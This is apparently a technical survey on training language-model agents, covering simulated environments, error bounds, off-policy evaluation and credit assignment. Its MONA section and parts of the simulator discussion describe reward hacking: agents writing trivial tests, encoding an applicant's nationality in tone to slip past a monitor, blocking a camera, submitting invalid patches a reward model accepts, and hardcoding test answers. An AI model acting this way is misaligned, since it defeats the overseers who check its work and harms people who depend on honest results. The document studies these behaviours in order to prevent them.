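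For search agents, the same simulator generated worlds around databases of fictional facts, so the agent could not answer from memory. After 60 training steps, its score on WideSearch, a test of collecting facts from the real web, rose from 34.0 to 50.3, compared with 45.6 after the same number of steps with a live search engine. The simulated results were designed to leave out full answers, and the agent learned to open about 4 pages per episode, up from 2.5, while the agent trained with the live engine learned to open only 1.5. Harder practice may therefore explain the advantage as well as simulation does. Search also has no changing state in the sense used here.

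The two projects had different results on whether the simulator's quality matters. Lyu and colleagues found no benefit from replacing the 30-billion-parameter simulator with a 235-billion-parameter one. In *Qwen-AgentWorld*, training on simulated office and file-management tasks raised agents' scores on one test by 7.1 points when the simulator was specially trained, but not at all when it was a general-purpose model. A possible reason is that any consistent reply is correct when the tool is invented, whereas replies that imitate existing software can be wrong.

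### Simulated test runs

*SWE-World* (Sun, Song et al., 2026) simulates only part of the sandbox in which an agent repairs code. The agent reads and edits actual files, so a deleted file stays deleted. When it runs a program, a language model predicts the output, and when it submits a patch, another model predicts the test report and the reward. Both models can see a correct patch that is hidden from the agent. Since nothing has to be installed, the training set can include projects that fail to build in a container. Sun and colleagues gathered 16,600 tasks from 3,763 code repositories this way.

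Qwen2.5-Coder-32B initially solved 6.2% of SWE-bench Verified. It solved 52.0% after imitating a stronger agent's simulated episodes, then 55.0% after reinforcement learning. The agent never ran a program during training, although the simulators had been trained on recordings from real containers. The reinforcement-learning stage added about 15 solved tasks out of 500, and Sun and colleagues don't compare it with the same stage in real containers.

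The simulator's mistakes lowered a fixed agent's success rate. MiniMax-M2.1 solved 68.4% of the tasks with real program output and 60.2% with output from the best simulator, with real tests checking the patches in both cases. The mistakes mattered less when the simulator was used to produce episodes to imitate. Equal numbers of simulated and real episodes gave 52.2% and 51.4% respectively.

### How errors add up

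Suppose that, after any history and action, the simulator's distribution over the next observation is within $e$ of the real one in total variation, meaning that the probabilities of any event under the two distributions differ by at most $e$. If $e=0.01$, we can sample the real and simulated observations jointly so that they match at least 99% of the time.

Now run the same policy in both environments with the same random numbers. While the two transcripts match, the policy takes the same actions in both, and each new observation differs with probability at most $e$. The chance that the transcripts still match after $T$ turns is therefore at least $(1-e)^T$. If they match to the end, so does the final reward. If they don't, two rewards between 0 and 1 can differ by at most 1. So the real value $J$ and the simulated value $\hat J$ of the policy satisfy

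$$|J-\hat J|\;\le\;1-(1-e)^T\;\le\;Te.$$

With a 1% error per turn and 60 turns, the simple bound $Te$ is 0.6 and the tighter one is 0.45. Under the tighter bound, a policy that succeeds 80% of the time in the simulator might succeed only 35% in reality. These figures do not include mistakes in the simulated reward.

Chen and colleagues prove a similar bound for DreamGym, with discounted rewards at every step:

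$$|J-\hat J|\;\le\;\frac{\varepsilon_R}{1-\gamma}+\frac{2\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\varepsilon_P,$$

where $\varepsilon_R$ and $\varepsilon_P$ are the largest errors in the reward and the next state, and $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward per step. They conclude that training in the simulator must improve the policy in reality if the simulated gain is large enough. With $\gamma=0.99$, $R_{\max}=1$ and $\varepsilon_P=0.01$, the second term is 198, although no policy's value can exceed 100. The guarantee is therefore empty unless the errors are far smaller. Chen and colleagues argue that they can be, but checked the simulator with ratings from GPT-4o, which don't measure either quantity.

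Both bounds describe the worst case, in which one wrong observation can ruin the episode. But a wrong timestamp in a file listing usually changes nothing, and an agent can rerun a command that gave a strange result. Errors that help in some episodes can also offset errors that hurt in others. MiniMax-M2.1 scored only about eight points lower with simulated program output.

Training can push the result towards the worst case because it raises $\hat J$, not $J$. Suppose one policy succeeds 50% of the time both in the simulator and in reality. Another uses an unusual command after which the simulator tends to report success, so it succeeds 65% of the time in the simulator but 20% in reality. Training would select the second policy. The simulator may still look accurate on recorded episodes, because that command rarely appears in them.

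Sun and colleagues observed this when they used a reward model that judged patches without reasoning first. After step 20, episodes became much shorter as the policy learned to submit brief, invalid patches that the reward model accepted. Training stayed stable with a version that reasoned before deciding. That version was still wrong about a quarter of the time on a test set, and about 22% of the patches it accepted there failed the real tests. A policy trained for longer might have learned to exploit those errors too.

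### Estimating a policy from stored data

Before letting a new agent act on a live system, a developer may want to know how well it would do. Off-policy evaluation estimates this from episodes that other agents recorded. The classical method, importance sampling, weights each recorded episode by

$$\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t\mid h_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t\mid h_t)}.$$

Importance sampling needs no world model because the environment's probabilities cancel, but its weights are products of per-turn probability ratios, which become extreme in long episodes. A ratio of 2 on each of 20 turns gives a weight of about a million. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which the weights reached a factor of about $10^{15}$.

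Their method, ADWM, simulates the new agent's episodes instead. It compresses each observation into a list of numbers. A diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it in stages, generates the list for the next observation from the history and the latest action. An adapter converts this list into input that the agent can read, and the agent chooses its next action. A small network predicts the reward. Because the model generates each observation as a whole, an early mistake can't spread from token to token within an observation, but mistakes still carry over from turn to turn.

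Liu and colleagues made policies of varying quality by replacing 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of an agent's actions with random ones. They compared ADWM's ranking of these policies with their true ranking in six experiments on question answering, science tasks, ALFWorld and WebShop. The average rank correlation was 0.82 for ADWM and 0.48 for the best classical method, where 1 is a perfect ranking.

This is an easy test, since the policies differ mainly in how often they act at random. Five of the six rankings contain only five policies, and the 95% confidence interval for one of them runs from −0.91 to 1.00. ADWM also favours observations that lead to actions the new agent is likely to take. This could bias the estimates, because a real environment's response can't depend on what the agent will do later. However, in a single run on WebShop, removing this preference lowered the correlation from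 0.90 to 0.30. Liu and colleagues don't claim that the estimated values themselves are accurate. The method might help a developer choose which of several agents to test first, but it can't show that one of them is safe to deploy.

### Generated environments that run

Another way to get more environments is to generate them as programs. A program keeps track of its state, so a file the agent deletes stays deleted, and a trainer can copy, inspect and reset the program.

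*CUA-Gym* (2026) builds working imitations of websites for agents that use a computer. One agent studies the real site and writes a specification, and others write and test the code until it matches. The trainer can read, set or reset each imitation's state through an interface, so the same mail program can start with an empty inbox, a project close to its deadline or a large backlog. *PhoneBuddy* (2026) similarly uses imitation Android apps and mixes them with training on real phones.

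For command-line work, *Endless Terminals* (2026) generates tasks without human annotation, and *Tmax* (2026) provides 13,565 environments with controlled difficulty and variety. *Tmax* used only outcome rewards, and its 9B model had the best score on Terminal-Bench 2.0 among open models under 10B parameters. The same recipe improved results on software repair and competition mathematics. *SETA* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B in its own terminal environments. The model averaged 10.7% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, compared with 3.6% for the best run of the untrained model and 6.7% for an 8B model trained on Endless Terminals. A stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, improved only from 40% to 43%, with a margin of 2.5 points.

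| Environment | What it guarantees | What it costs | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model simulator | Nothing; consistency depends on the model | Model calls on every turn, and often recordings to train on | Wrong or contradictory replies |
| Actual files with simulated execution | Edits persist | A model call for each program run | False test results |
| Generated program | Code carries out every action, and the trainer can reset the state | Writing and checking the program, then running a copy for each rollout | Differences from the real service; a faulty verifier |
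| Real service | Real behaviour | Time, fees and rate limits | Lasting harm, and no reset |

A generated program follows its own rules exactly, but those rules may differ from the rules of the real application it imitates. If an imitation shop accepts a payment that the real shop would refuse, its error on that action is as large as any simulator's, and it repeats the error every time. *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World* (2026) raises the same concern about simulated applications that look right but only approximate what happens behind the screen, such as payment processing.

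Running code doesn't guarantee useful practice either, since training on EnvScaler's environments left Shen and colleagues' model no better at running the simulated shop.

### Learning to predict consequences

The policy itself can learn to predict what its actions will do. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025) uses this as training before reinforcement learning. The agent tries actions around the states in expert demonstrations, and the policy learns to predict the observation that follows each one. This needs no reward or separate simulator. *Counterfactual Distillation* (2026) describes a version without expert demonstrations, in which the untrained model attempts each task four times and then learns from three random turns of its best attempt.

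*ECHO* (2026) makes the predictions part of reinforcement learning by adding a second term to the GRPO loss:

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{GRPO}}-\frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{t}\sum_{k}\log\pi_\theta\big(o_{t+1,k}\mid h_t,a_t,o_{t+1,<k}\big),$$

where $o_{t+1,k}$ is the $k$-th token of the terminal's reply, $N$ is the number of such tokens, and $\lambda$ sets the weight. The usual reason for masking these tokens doesn't apply to the new term, since it doesn't involve the advantage. Even a group in which every rollout fails therefore gives the model something to learn from. On recordings from another model, *ECHO* predicted terminal output much better than before training, whereas GRPO alone barely improved. *Qwen-AgentWorld* credits a method of this kind with roughly doubling performance on Terminal-Bench 2.0.

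The benefit may come partly from wider exploration. In *Don't Mask the Environment*, Zhang and colleagues compared models trained only to imitate commands with models also trained to predict the commands' output. Training on imitation alone made a model worse at predicting output than it was before. After GRPO, both kinds of model showed about the same variety in how they began a command, but those trained on prediction kept more variety in the later parts, such as options and file paths. Their rollouts therefore gave GRPO more alternatives to compare.

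Predicting every token of terminal output may not be the best training objective, because much of that output consists of file names and code found in only one project. *Antares* (2026), which trains models to locate security flaws, compared token prediction with an objective based on the model's internal representation of the output. The representation-based objective gave a better starting point at every model size.

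*Qwen-AgentWorld* made prediction a separate reinforcement-learning task. The model reads a recorded history and an action, writes the next observation, and receives a reward based on how well its prediction matches the recorded observation. The task is stateless, even when the recording comes from a stateful environment. The table shows scores before and after this training, with no further training on acting.

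| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 33.3 | 39.6 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 64.5 | 67.9 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 42.2 | 47.4 |
| BFCL v4 (function calls) | 62.3 | 71.3 |

The starting model had been through supervised training but not this stage of reinforcement learning. Without a comparison model given the same amount of reinforcement learning on, say, mathematics, we can't tell how much of the gain came from learning about environments and how much from general practice in reasoning.

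### Predicting before acting

An agent can use a world model to try out an action in its reasoning before running it. In one Terminal-Bench task, a mail server rejected messages to a mailing list. Before the prediction training, the Qwen model wrongly predicted that a routing setting would fix this, and tried variations until time ran out. After the training, it predicted that the server would reject the address before consulting the routing. It added the address to the list of known recipients and passed the tests.

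On Terminal-Bench, the share of explicit predictions that were correct rose from 69.9% to 78.3%. This accuracy is useful for checking the next command but poor for long plans. If errors were independent, five predictions in a row would all be correct only 29% of the time.

Accurate predictions don't ensure good planning either. The untrained model in the warehouse study could compute the effects of a plan but often didn't.

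Predictions can also help an agent choose among finished attempts. Sun and colleagues generated eight patches for each bug and submitted the one their reward model rated highest, which raised success from 55.0% to 68.2%. But the reward model's input includes the correct patch and the tests. A developer with a new bug has no correct patch, so the gain would probably be smaller in ordinary use.

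## The view that stateful tasks should be cut into separate steps

A trainer can avoid running the environment by replacing it with a world model, or by cutting episodes into single decisions and scoring each one separately. Each decision then resembles a mathematics problem, with one prompt, one response and one score. Some developers split episodes this way to save the cost of running sandboxes. Some safety researchers propose a different method, in which the model still acts in the environment but later rewards don't affect how it learns earlier actions. Training then doesn't reward the model for setting up a way to cheat several turns later.

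### Training on recorded situations

Public software projects keep a record of millions of past bug fixes. Wei, Duchenne and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RL*, turned these records into training problems. They filtered GitHub's history down to about 11 million accepted pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project, and selected ones that fixed a reported bug. The model reads the bug report and the full contents of the files the developer changed, along with some related files the developer left alone. (Without the extra files, the model learned to edit every file in the prompt.) It then writes one set of edits, which earns

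$$R=\begin{cases}-1 & \text{if the format is wrong,}\\ \text{sim}(\text{patch},\text{patch}^*) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Here $\text{patch}^*$ is the developer's own fix, and sim uses a standard Python function to score the similarity of two pieces of text from 0 to 1. No code runs, so training needs no sandbox. The partial credit was important, because when Wei and colleagues rewarded only exact matches, the average reward was still close to zero at the end of training.

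Similarity to the developer's fix is a rough substitute for correctness. A working fix that looks nothing like it gets a low score, while a near-copy with one wrong character scores almost 1. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that this may discourage the model from finding other fixes that work.

They trained Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, with GRPO. Given the right files and one attempt per bug, the trained model fixed 34.8% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified. A copy trained by imitation, using the same pull requests as a starting point, fixed 29.6%. The untrained model fixed 5.4%, but 88% of its answers had the wrong format, so part of the gain came from learning the format. Training also helped on other single-answer tasks, such as predicting the output of short programs, where accuracy rose from 61.9% to 75.5%.

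The best-known result, 41.0%, comes from a fixed pipeline that locates files, writes 500 patches for each bug and uses tests to choose one. The model never decides what to look at next, so the result shows that it writes better patches but doesn't test whether it has become a better agent.

### What carried over to agents

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Kimi-Dev*, tested whether such skills help a model that has to choose its own actions. They trained a 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on about 150 billion tokens, mostly drawn from GitHub, and then on examples of step-by-step reasoning. Reinforcement learning followed on two single-turn tasks:

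- Writing a patch, with a reward of 1 if it passes all the tests.
- Writing a test, with a reward of 1 if it fails on the faulty code and passes on the fixed code.

A sandbox runs the tests, but the model never receives the output and gets no second turn. The reward therefore measures whether the code works, while training stays stateless for the model.

To turn the model into an agent, Yang and colleagues trained it to imitate 5,016 recorded episodes in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet fixed bugs over many turns. With no further reinforcement learning, it solved 48.6% of SWE-bench Verified. They repeated the imitation training on earlier checkpoints of the model and with fewer episodes. The fully trained model needed only 100 episodes to match the best result the original Qwen model reached with all 5,016.

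Reinforcement learning accounts for only part of that saving. With 200 or more episodes, a copy of the model whose training stopped after the GitHub data adapted about as efficiently as the copies that were trained further. With no episodes, the model did worse as an agent after reinforcement learning than just before it. Yang and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning had fitted it too closely to the single-turn format.

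They also checked where in an episode the improvement appeared. Another model marked the moment when the agent had finished its first fix but had not yet tested it. The table shows the number of successes over three attempts at each of the 500 bugs.

| Starting model | Correct at the first fix | Gained afterwards | Correct at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen2.5 | 484 | 94 | 578 |
| After all single-turn training | 605 | 113 | 718 |

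Of the 140 additional successes, 121 were already correct at the first fix. The agent also became somewhat better at recovering from a wrong first fix, and the net share of these attempts that it later repaired rose from 9% to 13%. Most of what carried over was therefore the skill that the single-turn tasks had trained directly. The agent's habits of exploring and testing probably came more from the Claude episodes.

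Results from 2026, described in earlier sections, suggest some transfer in both directions. Lyu and colleagues' customer-service agents improved after training on mathematics and search alone, and improved further when training included simulated tools and incomplete requests. In the other direction, terminal training in *Tmax* improved performance on competition mathematics.

### Separate calls that share one result

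*Agent Lightning* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) splits the training data into separate steps but keeps them linked to the final reward. The system lets an agent run as usual and records each call to the language model as a separate example with an input, an output and a reward. For instance, if a search agent makes one call to write a query and another to write the answer from the retrieved passages, the two calls become two examples.

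The method works because an episode's gradient is a sum over turns, so a trainer can compute each turn's part separately. The trainer also doesn't have to join the whole episode into one long sequence and mask the environment's replies. The input for each turn can be whatever the agent's software supplied at that point, such as a summary or instructions for a particular role.

Agent Lightning has a module for dividing the final reward among the calls, but the published version gives every call the full reward. It therefore assigns credit much as whole-episode training does, except that GRPO compares calls instead of rollouts. Suppose one attempt succeeds in two calls and another fails in six. The average reward is 0.5 per attempt but $2/8=0.25$ per call, so each call in the success gets an advantage of $+0.75$ instead of $+0.5$, and each call in the failure gets $-0.25$ instead of $-0.5$.

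Luo and colleagues report steady improvement on database queries, questions about Wikipedia and arithmetic with a calculator, none of which requires the agent to change anything. In a sandbox, the calls would still depend on one another through the files, no matter how the trainer stored the calls.

### States that the recordings do not contain

Recorded situations come from people or from other agents. In *SWE-RL*, the model always starts from code that a developer was about to fix, but when it works as an agent, it also has to deal with code it has just broken.

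The same problem arises when the recordings cover whole episodes. Deng, Dou and colleagues (2024), in *From Novice to Expert*, cut an expert's episode after every action. At each cut, the model reads the expert's history and proposes the next action. One version of the training then makes the expert's action more likely relative to the model's. An episode of 20 actions yields 20 problems that a trainer can run in parallel without an environment. But the method treats every departure from the expert as a mistake, even when another action would work equally well. Each problem also starts from the expert's history, so the model never faces the consequences of its own actions.

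Ross and Bagnell (2010) worked out how much this can cost. They studied behaviour cloning, in which a learner imitates an expert's recorded actions. Suppose that an episode has $H$ steps, each worth a reward between 0 and 1, and that the expert always takes the same action in a given state. Suppose also that, at each step, the learner has a probability $\epsilon$ of choosing a different action in the states the expert visits. As *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) restates the result, the learner's expected total reward $J(\hat\pi)$ falls short of the expert's, $J(\pi^*)$, by at most about

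$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\;\lesssim\;\min\{H,\ \epsilon H^2\}.$$

Until its first mistake, the learner sees the same kinds of states as the expert, so the chance that the first mistake comes at step $t$ is at most $\epsilon$. After that, it may be somewhere the recordings never covered, and in the worst case it earns nothing from then on. It therefore loses at most $H-t+1$, and adding up the steps gives

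$$\sum_{t=1}^{H}\epsilon\,(H-t+1)=\frac{\epsilon H(H+1)}{2}.$$

With a 1% error rate and 60 steps, the loss could reach 18.3 out of a possible 60. *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (2021) notes that Ross and Bagnell also showed the $H^2$ factor can't be improved for behaviour cloning in general.

The $H^2$ in the bound depends on counting a reward at every step. If the only reward is 1 for final success, a mistake can reduce the total reward by at most 1, so the loss is at most $\epsilon H$, or 0.6 in this example. The bound also assumes that the learner may never recover from a mistake. An agent that can undo a bad edit will usually lose much less.

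The usual remedy is to let the learner act and ask the expert what to do in the states the learner reaches. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* proves that this can't beat behaviour cloning in the worst case. If no action can repair the first mistake, advice about the next step is useless. Such advice should be more useful in software repair, where most mistakes are reversible.

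The theorem covers imitation, not the rewards used in *SWE-RL* and *Kimi-Dev*. But those rewards leave the same gap, because a high score on recorded states doesn't guarantee good decisions in the states an agent reaches through its own actions. The imitation stage in *Kimi-Dev* also has this weakness, since its episodes came from Claude rather than from the model being trained.

### MONA: approval in place of later rewards

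The safety proposal is *MONA*, or myopic optimization with non-myopic approval (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025). It keeps the agent in its environment, where it faces the results of its own actions, and changes only the signal used to train each action.

Their target is multi-step reward hacking. An agent does this when it earns a high reward through an undesired strategy in which at least two steps are needed and neither is enough alone. For example, an agent might first weaken a test and later submit code that passes it. Ordinary reinforcement learning can teach the first step because the later reward counts towards it. It chooses the action $a_t$ in state $s_t$ to maximize

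$$r(s_t,a_t)+\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j>t}\gamma^{\,j-t}r(s_j,a_j)\Big],$$

whereas MONA maximizes

$$r^I(s_t,a_t)+r^A(s_t,a_t).$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward, and $r^A$ is an overseer's approval, a judgement of how much the action will help later. The overseer can be a person or a model, but must not base the judgement on what happened afterwards. Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent trained this way has no incentive to control later states or rewards, but it still has an incentive to make its current action look good to the overseer.

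An overseer's approval resembles a critic's estimate of future reward, except that a critic learns from outcomes. If the approval always equalled the true expected future reward, MONA would become ordinary reinforcement learning, and the cheating would return. MONA's safety therefore depends on the overseer's approval differing from the expected reward wherever the reward is wrong.

The table compares how these methods cut up a task.

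| Method | Situations used in training | What scores a step | Does the final result affect earlier steps? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-RL | Recorded bugs | Similarity to the real fix | There is only one step |
| Kimi-Dev, reinforcement learning | Recorded bugs | Tests | There is only one step |
| Deng and colleagues | An expert's episodes | Comparison with the expert's action | No |
| Agent Lightning | The agent's own episodes | The final result | Yes |
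| MONA | The agent's own episodes | Immediate reward plus approval | No |

### The three experiments

In the first experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model turns a description of a programming problem into ten tests, then writes code. A language model scores the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they cover. The code's reward is the fraction of the model's own tests that it passes. MONA and ordinary reinforcement learning use the same rewards, but only ordinary reinforcement learning passes the code's reward back to the test-writing step.

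For example, suppose thorough tests earn a reward of 0.9 and the code then earns 0.6 for passing 60% of them, while trivial tests earn 0.8 and the code earns 1.0 for passing them all. Under ordinary training, the model learns to write trivial tests, because their total reward is higher ($0.8+1.0$ versus $0.9+0.6$). With MONA, it learns to write thorough tests instead, because only the reward for the tests counts in the first step (0.9 versus 0.8).

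With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that all had the same answer, then code that passed them without solving the problem. Training with MONA led to lower measured reward, but the code did better on separate, high-quality tests. This pattern held over ten training runs per method.

In the second experiment, the model rewrites a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decides on the loan from the rewritten text alone. A monitor penalizes any mention of nationality. In this artificial data, nationality predicts the right answer every time, while the applicant's cash flow predicts it 70% of the time.

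Ordinary training produced a near-perfect score and almost no penalties, because the model learned to hide the applicant's nationality in its tone. For a Welsh teacher with an income of \$61,468 and expenses of \$61,113, it wrote favourably about the applicant's debts. For an English applicant with the same figures, it warned about the narrow margin. When the researchers changed only the nationality, the ordinary model's score fell sharply, while the MONA model's stayed the same. MONA scored about 70%, the highest score possible without using nationality.

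The monitor itself made little difference. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalizing them, and the ordinary model still hid the information in its tone.

In the third experiment, Camera Dropbox, an agent on a small grid earns a reward of 1 for each box it pushes into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. If the agent first blocks the camera with one box, it can push in both and earn 2. Each step subtracts 0.01 from the reward and an episode lasts at most 50 steps, so the second box always adds more reward than the extra steps take away. Agents that took rewards further in the future into account learned to block the camera, while the MONA agent pushed in one box and stopped.

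Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, rechecked this contrast using the original team's released data. Agents trained with ordinary PPO cheated in 91.5% of episodes and behaved as intended in 7.7%. Agents trained with MONA cheated in 0% and behaved as intended in 99.9%. The recheck confirms the published numbers but did not involve a new training run.

Heath's own experiments replaced the perfect overseer with simple classifiers trained on examples of good and bad behaviour. The best run never cheated, but it did the task as intended in only 11.9% of episodes. These runs used at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, and most had a single seed. An agent that has barely learned to push a box has little ability to cheat, so these runs are weak evidence about whether learned approval is safe.

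It is also unclear how much of the first experiment's result comes from MONA itself. Filan (2025), in *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, pointed out to Lindner, one of MONA's developers, that trivial tests can be fully correct. A scorer that judged only correctness would have given trivial and thorough tests the same reward, so training with MONA would not have favoured thorough ones. Lindner replied that the scorer probably rated thorough tests slightly higher, as a human would, and that the team had not tried a correctness-only scorer. MONA removes the extra reward for preparing to cheat, but something else has to favour honest preparation.

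MONA also does not prevent cheating within one step. The model sometimes wrote code that listed each test's expected answer, so the researchers penalized long programs to discourage this.

### When the overseer cannot foresee the result

In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues tried to improve the overseer's forecasts by checking what happened next, but the cheating returned. A frozen copy of the model made the loan decision after each rewritten application, and the result served as the approval. The model soon learned to hide nationality in a way that influenced the frozen copy, even though no reward flowed back from the agent's own later step.

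This makes it hard to combine MONA with the methods in earlier sections. In mathematics, Kazemnejad and colleagues measure a step by sampling new endings from it, which makes credit more accurate by making it depend on outcomes. If the final reward is wrong, the agent also learns to exploit that reward faster when credit is more accurate.

Farquhar and colleagues list six sources of approval, in roughly decreasing order of safety. Their main experiments used approval of the second kind.

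| Source of approval | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| The overseer's forecast of finishing the task personally | The agent learns only plans the overseer could carry out |
| The overseer's forecast of the action's value | The agent can't learn moves whose point the overseer misses |
| A forecast by a research team or prediction market | Forecasters may expect a high reward without objecting to how the agent gets it |
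| The overseer finishes the task in a simulator | The agent may steer the overseer into completing a cheat |
| The agent finishes the task in a simulator | The agent can learn any cheat that works there |
| The actual final reward | Identical to ordinary reinforcement learning |

Filan described the dangerous case as partial foresight, where the overseer correctly expects a good result but doesn't see that the agent will reach it by cheating. For example, an overseer might approve an agent's proposal to set up a company because it will probably be profitable, without being able to predict how it would earn the profit. An overseer who sees no benefit in a strange action won't approve it, and one who sees the whole plan will reject it. Lindner thought partial foresight less likely than these two safe cases, but agreed that a prediction market could produce it.

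Limited foresight also reduces performance. In Shen and colleagues' warehouse problem, an overseer who judged each day's order only by that day's sales would see no value in ordering stock for the next day. An agent trained with MONA would learn the overseer's mistake, whereas training on the final profit would eventually correct it.

A compromise is to let each reward reinforce actions taken up to a few steps earlier and rely on approval to account for later effects. In Camera Dropbox, agents with noisy approval needed this multi-step credit to do the task well, and even with a lot of noise, some step limits gave good performance without cheating. To choose a safe limit in a real task, however, a developer would have to know roughly how many steps a cheat takes.

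Farquhar and colleagues accept that an agent trained with MONA would probably miss moves like AlphaGo's move 37 against the Go champion Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to experts. In January 2025 they advised against using MONA on the systems of the time and recommended improving monitoring first. Lindner expects MONA agents could still surpass humans, because people can often recognize a good research proposal that they could not have written.

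The three experiments can't show how large the loss would be, because each contained a cheat that ordinary training could find. Filan suggested a cleaner test in Go, where the reward is exactly right. A program would learn from a strong amateur's judgements instead of game results, and its final strength would show how far an agent can surpass its overseer.

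## Does equal credit for every turn fail in long episodes?

The usual argument for finer credit is that a single final reward becomes less informative as tasks get longer. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, reports this problem and finds that researchers respond by creating signals for individual steps. Yet Shen and colleagues' planning agents learned tasks of about 60 turns with equal credit from one final reward. The dispute is therefore about how much equal credit hurts learning, and whether the harm grows with length.

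### A model with one decision that matters

Suppose an episode consists of $T$ independent choices between two options. Each choice has its own parameter $\theta_t$, and the policy takes the first option with probability $1/(1+e^{-\theta_t})$. Every $\theta_t$ is 0, so the policy takes each option half the time. The gradient of the log-probability with respect to $\theta_t$ is then $+1/2$ if the policy took the first option and $-1/2$ if it took the second. Only one choice affects the reward, which is 1 if the policy makes that choice correctly and 0 otherwise. The trainer doesn't know which choice it is.

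The average reward is 1/2. With that as the baseline, the advantage is $+1/2$ after a success and $-1/2$ after a failure. Let the first option be the correct one on the decisive choice. That choice then gets the same gradient in every rollout:

$$\tfrac12\times\tfrac12=\tfrac14\qquad\text{or}\qquad\big(-\tfrac12\big)\times\big(-\tfrac12\big)=\tfrac14.$$

On every other choice, the option taken has nothing to do with the result, so the gradient is $+1/4$ or $-1/4$ with equal probability. Averaging over $N$ rollouts leaves the signal at 1/4 and shrinks the noise. Combined over the $T-1$ irrelevant choices, the noise has a typical size of

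$$\frac14\sqrt{\frac{T-1}{N}},$$

which equals the signal when $N=T-1$. An episode of 60 turns therefore needs 59 rollouts before the signal is as large as the noise.

Correct turn-level credit removes all the noise. It gives the decisive choice an advantage of $+1/2$ or $-1/2$ and every other choice an advantage of 0, so each rollout produces a gradient of exactly 1/4 at the decisive turn and 0 at every other turn.

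This noise doesn't necessarily slow learning. In the model above, the decisive parameter moves by the same amount per rollout whether the episode has one turn or a thousand. The other parameters drift at random, which doesn't affect the reward. The noise does harm when choices share parameters, as they do in a language model. If a single parameter controlled all 60 choices, one rollout would move it in the right direction half the time, in the wrong direction about 40% of the time, and not at all the rest of the time. *RTPO* (2026) warns that a shared advantage can reverse the intended update because it mixes a turn's own effect with the effects of earlier states and later chance events. Over enough rollouts, the average update still points in the right direction.

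Zhang blames the same kind of noise for the echo trap, although training also collapsed that way on a task with only one turn.

### Why length alone does not set the cost

Zhang's survey estimates that in a 100-turn episode with a pass-or-fail reward, each action's signal-to-noise ratio falls to about a hundredth of its single-turn value. Elsewhere, however, the survey states that no universal multiplier based on length exists, because the noise also depends on the baseline, on which rollouts the policy produces, and on how the gradients of different actions vary together. In the coin-flip model with 100 turns, the signal matches the noise after 99 rollouts, which is close to the survey's factor of 100. But in a single rollout the noise is only $\sqrt{99}\approx10$ times the signal, and both numbers change with the assumptions.

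An agent favors one action on most turns, which reduces the noise those turns add to the gradient. If the policy takes its usual action 99% of the time, the variance of the gradient on that turn is proportional to $0.99\times0.01=0.0099$, compared with 0.25 for an even choice between two actions. Fifty-nine such turns together add about as much variance as 2.3 even choices.

Turns also depend on one another. If an agent always opens a file after a search has found it, opening the file isn't a separate choice and adds no noise. In other cases, dependence makes it unclear which turn deserves the credit. Suppose a repair succeeds only if the agent uses the same function name in two files, and the agent flips a coin to choose between two names for each file. After the agent picks either name for the first file, the chance of success is still 1/2, so the correct credit for that turn is 0 and the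 second turn gets all the credit. Because turns share parameters, the gradients of similar turns can also add up or cancel out.

Pernot and Retault (2026), in *Drowning in Routine*, call a turn routine if the distribution of the final reward is the same whichever possible action the policy takes, and critical otherwise. Decision density, $\rho$, is the expected number of critical turns divided by the length of the episode. They prove that under equal credit, routine turns add noise but no signal on average. If the number of critical turns stays fixed while routine turns are added, the signal-to-noise advantage of perfect turn-level credit over equal credit grows in proportion to $\rho^{-1/2}$. In the coin-flip model, $\rho=1/T$, so the advantage grows in proportion to $\sqrt T$, as before.

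A real critic makes errors, and these bring noise back into the routine turns. If the errors are random and average to zero, the advantage is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{\rho+\sigma^2}},$$

where $\sigma^2$ measures the noise that the critic adds per turn. With one critical turn in 51, a perfect critic gives $1/\sqrt{0.02}\approx7$, up to a constant. A critic with $\sigma^2=0.1$ gives only about 2.9. A critic that errs consistently in one direction can do worse, because it also misdirects the update.

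To test this, Pernot and Retault trained a small transformer to find its way through a series of doors. At some points only one door was correct. Between those points, they put a chosen number of others where every door was equally good.

| Critical turns | Signal-to-noise ratio, turn-level relative to equal credit | Training steps, equal credit relative to turn-level |
|---|---|---|
| All | 2.3 | 1.0 |
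| 1 in 51 | 17.4 | 2.1 |

The turn-level method's signal-to-noise ratio was 17 times as high at the start of training, but the method only halved the number of training steps. That comparison excludes the extra rollouts it ran from each visited state to estimate the state's value. The experiment did not use a language-model agent, and Pernot and Retault note that nobody has measured decision density in such agents.

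They conclude that a critic is unlikely to be worth using when most turns matter, even in long episodes. But their theorem holds the number of critical turns fixed. Suppose instead that all $T$ coin flips matter equally and the reward is the share that the policy gets right, so $\rho=1$. With equal credit, the expected gradient on each choice is $1/(4T)$, and it again takes $T-1$ rollouts for the combined noise to fall to the level of the combined signal. Turn-level credit again has no noise. Here, equal credit's noise falls on choices that affect the reward, so it can slow learning even if no parameters are shared. Equal credit can therefore require many rollouts either because critical turns are rare or because there are many of them.

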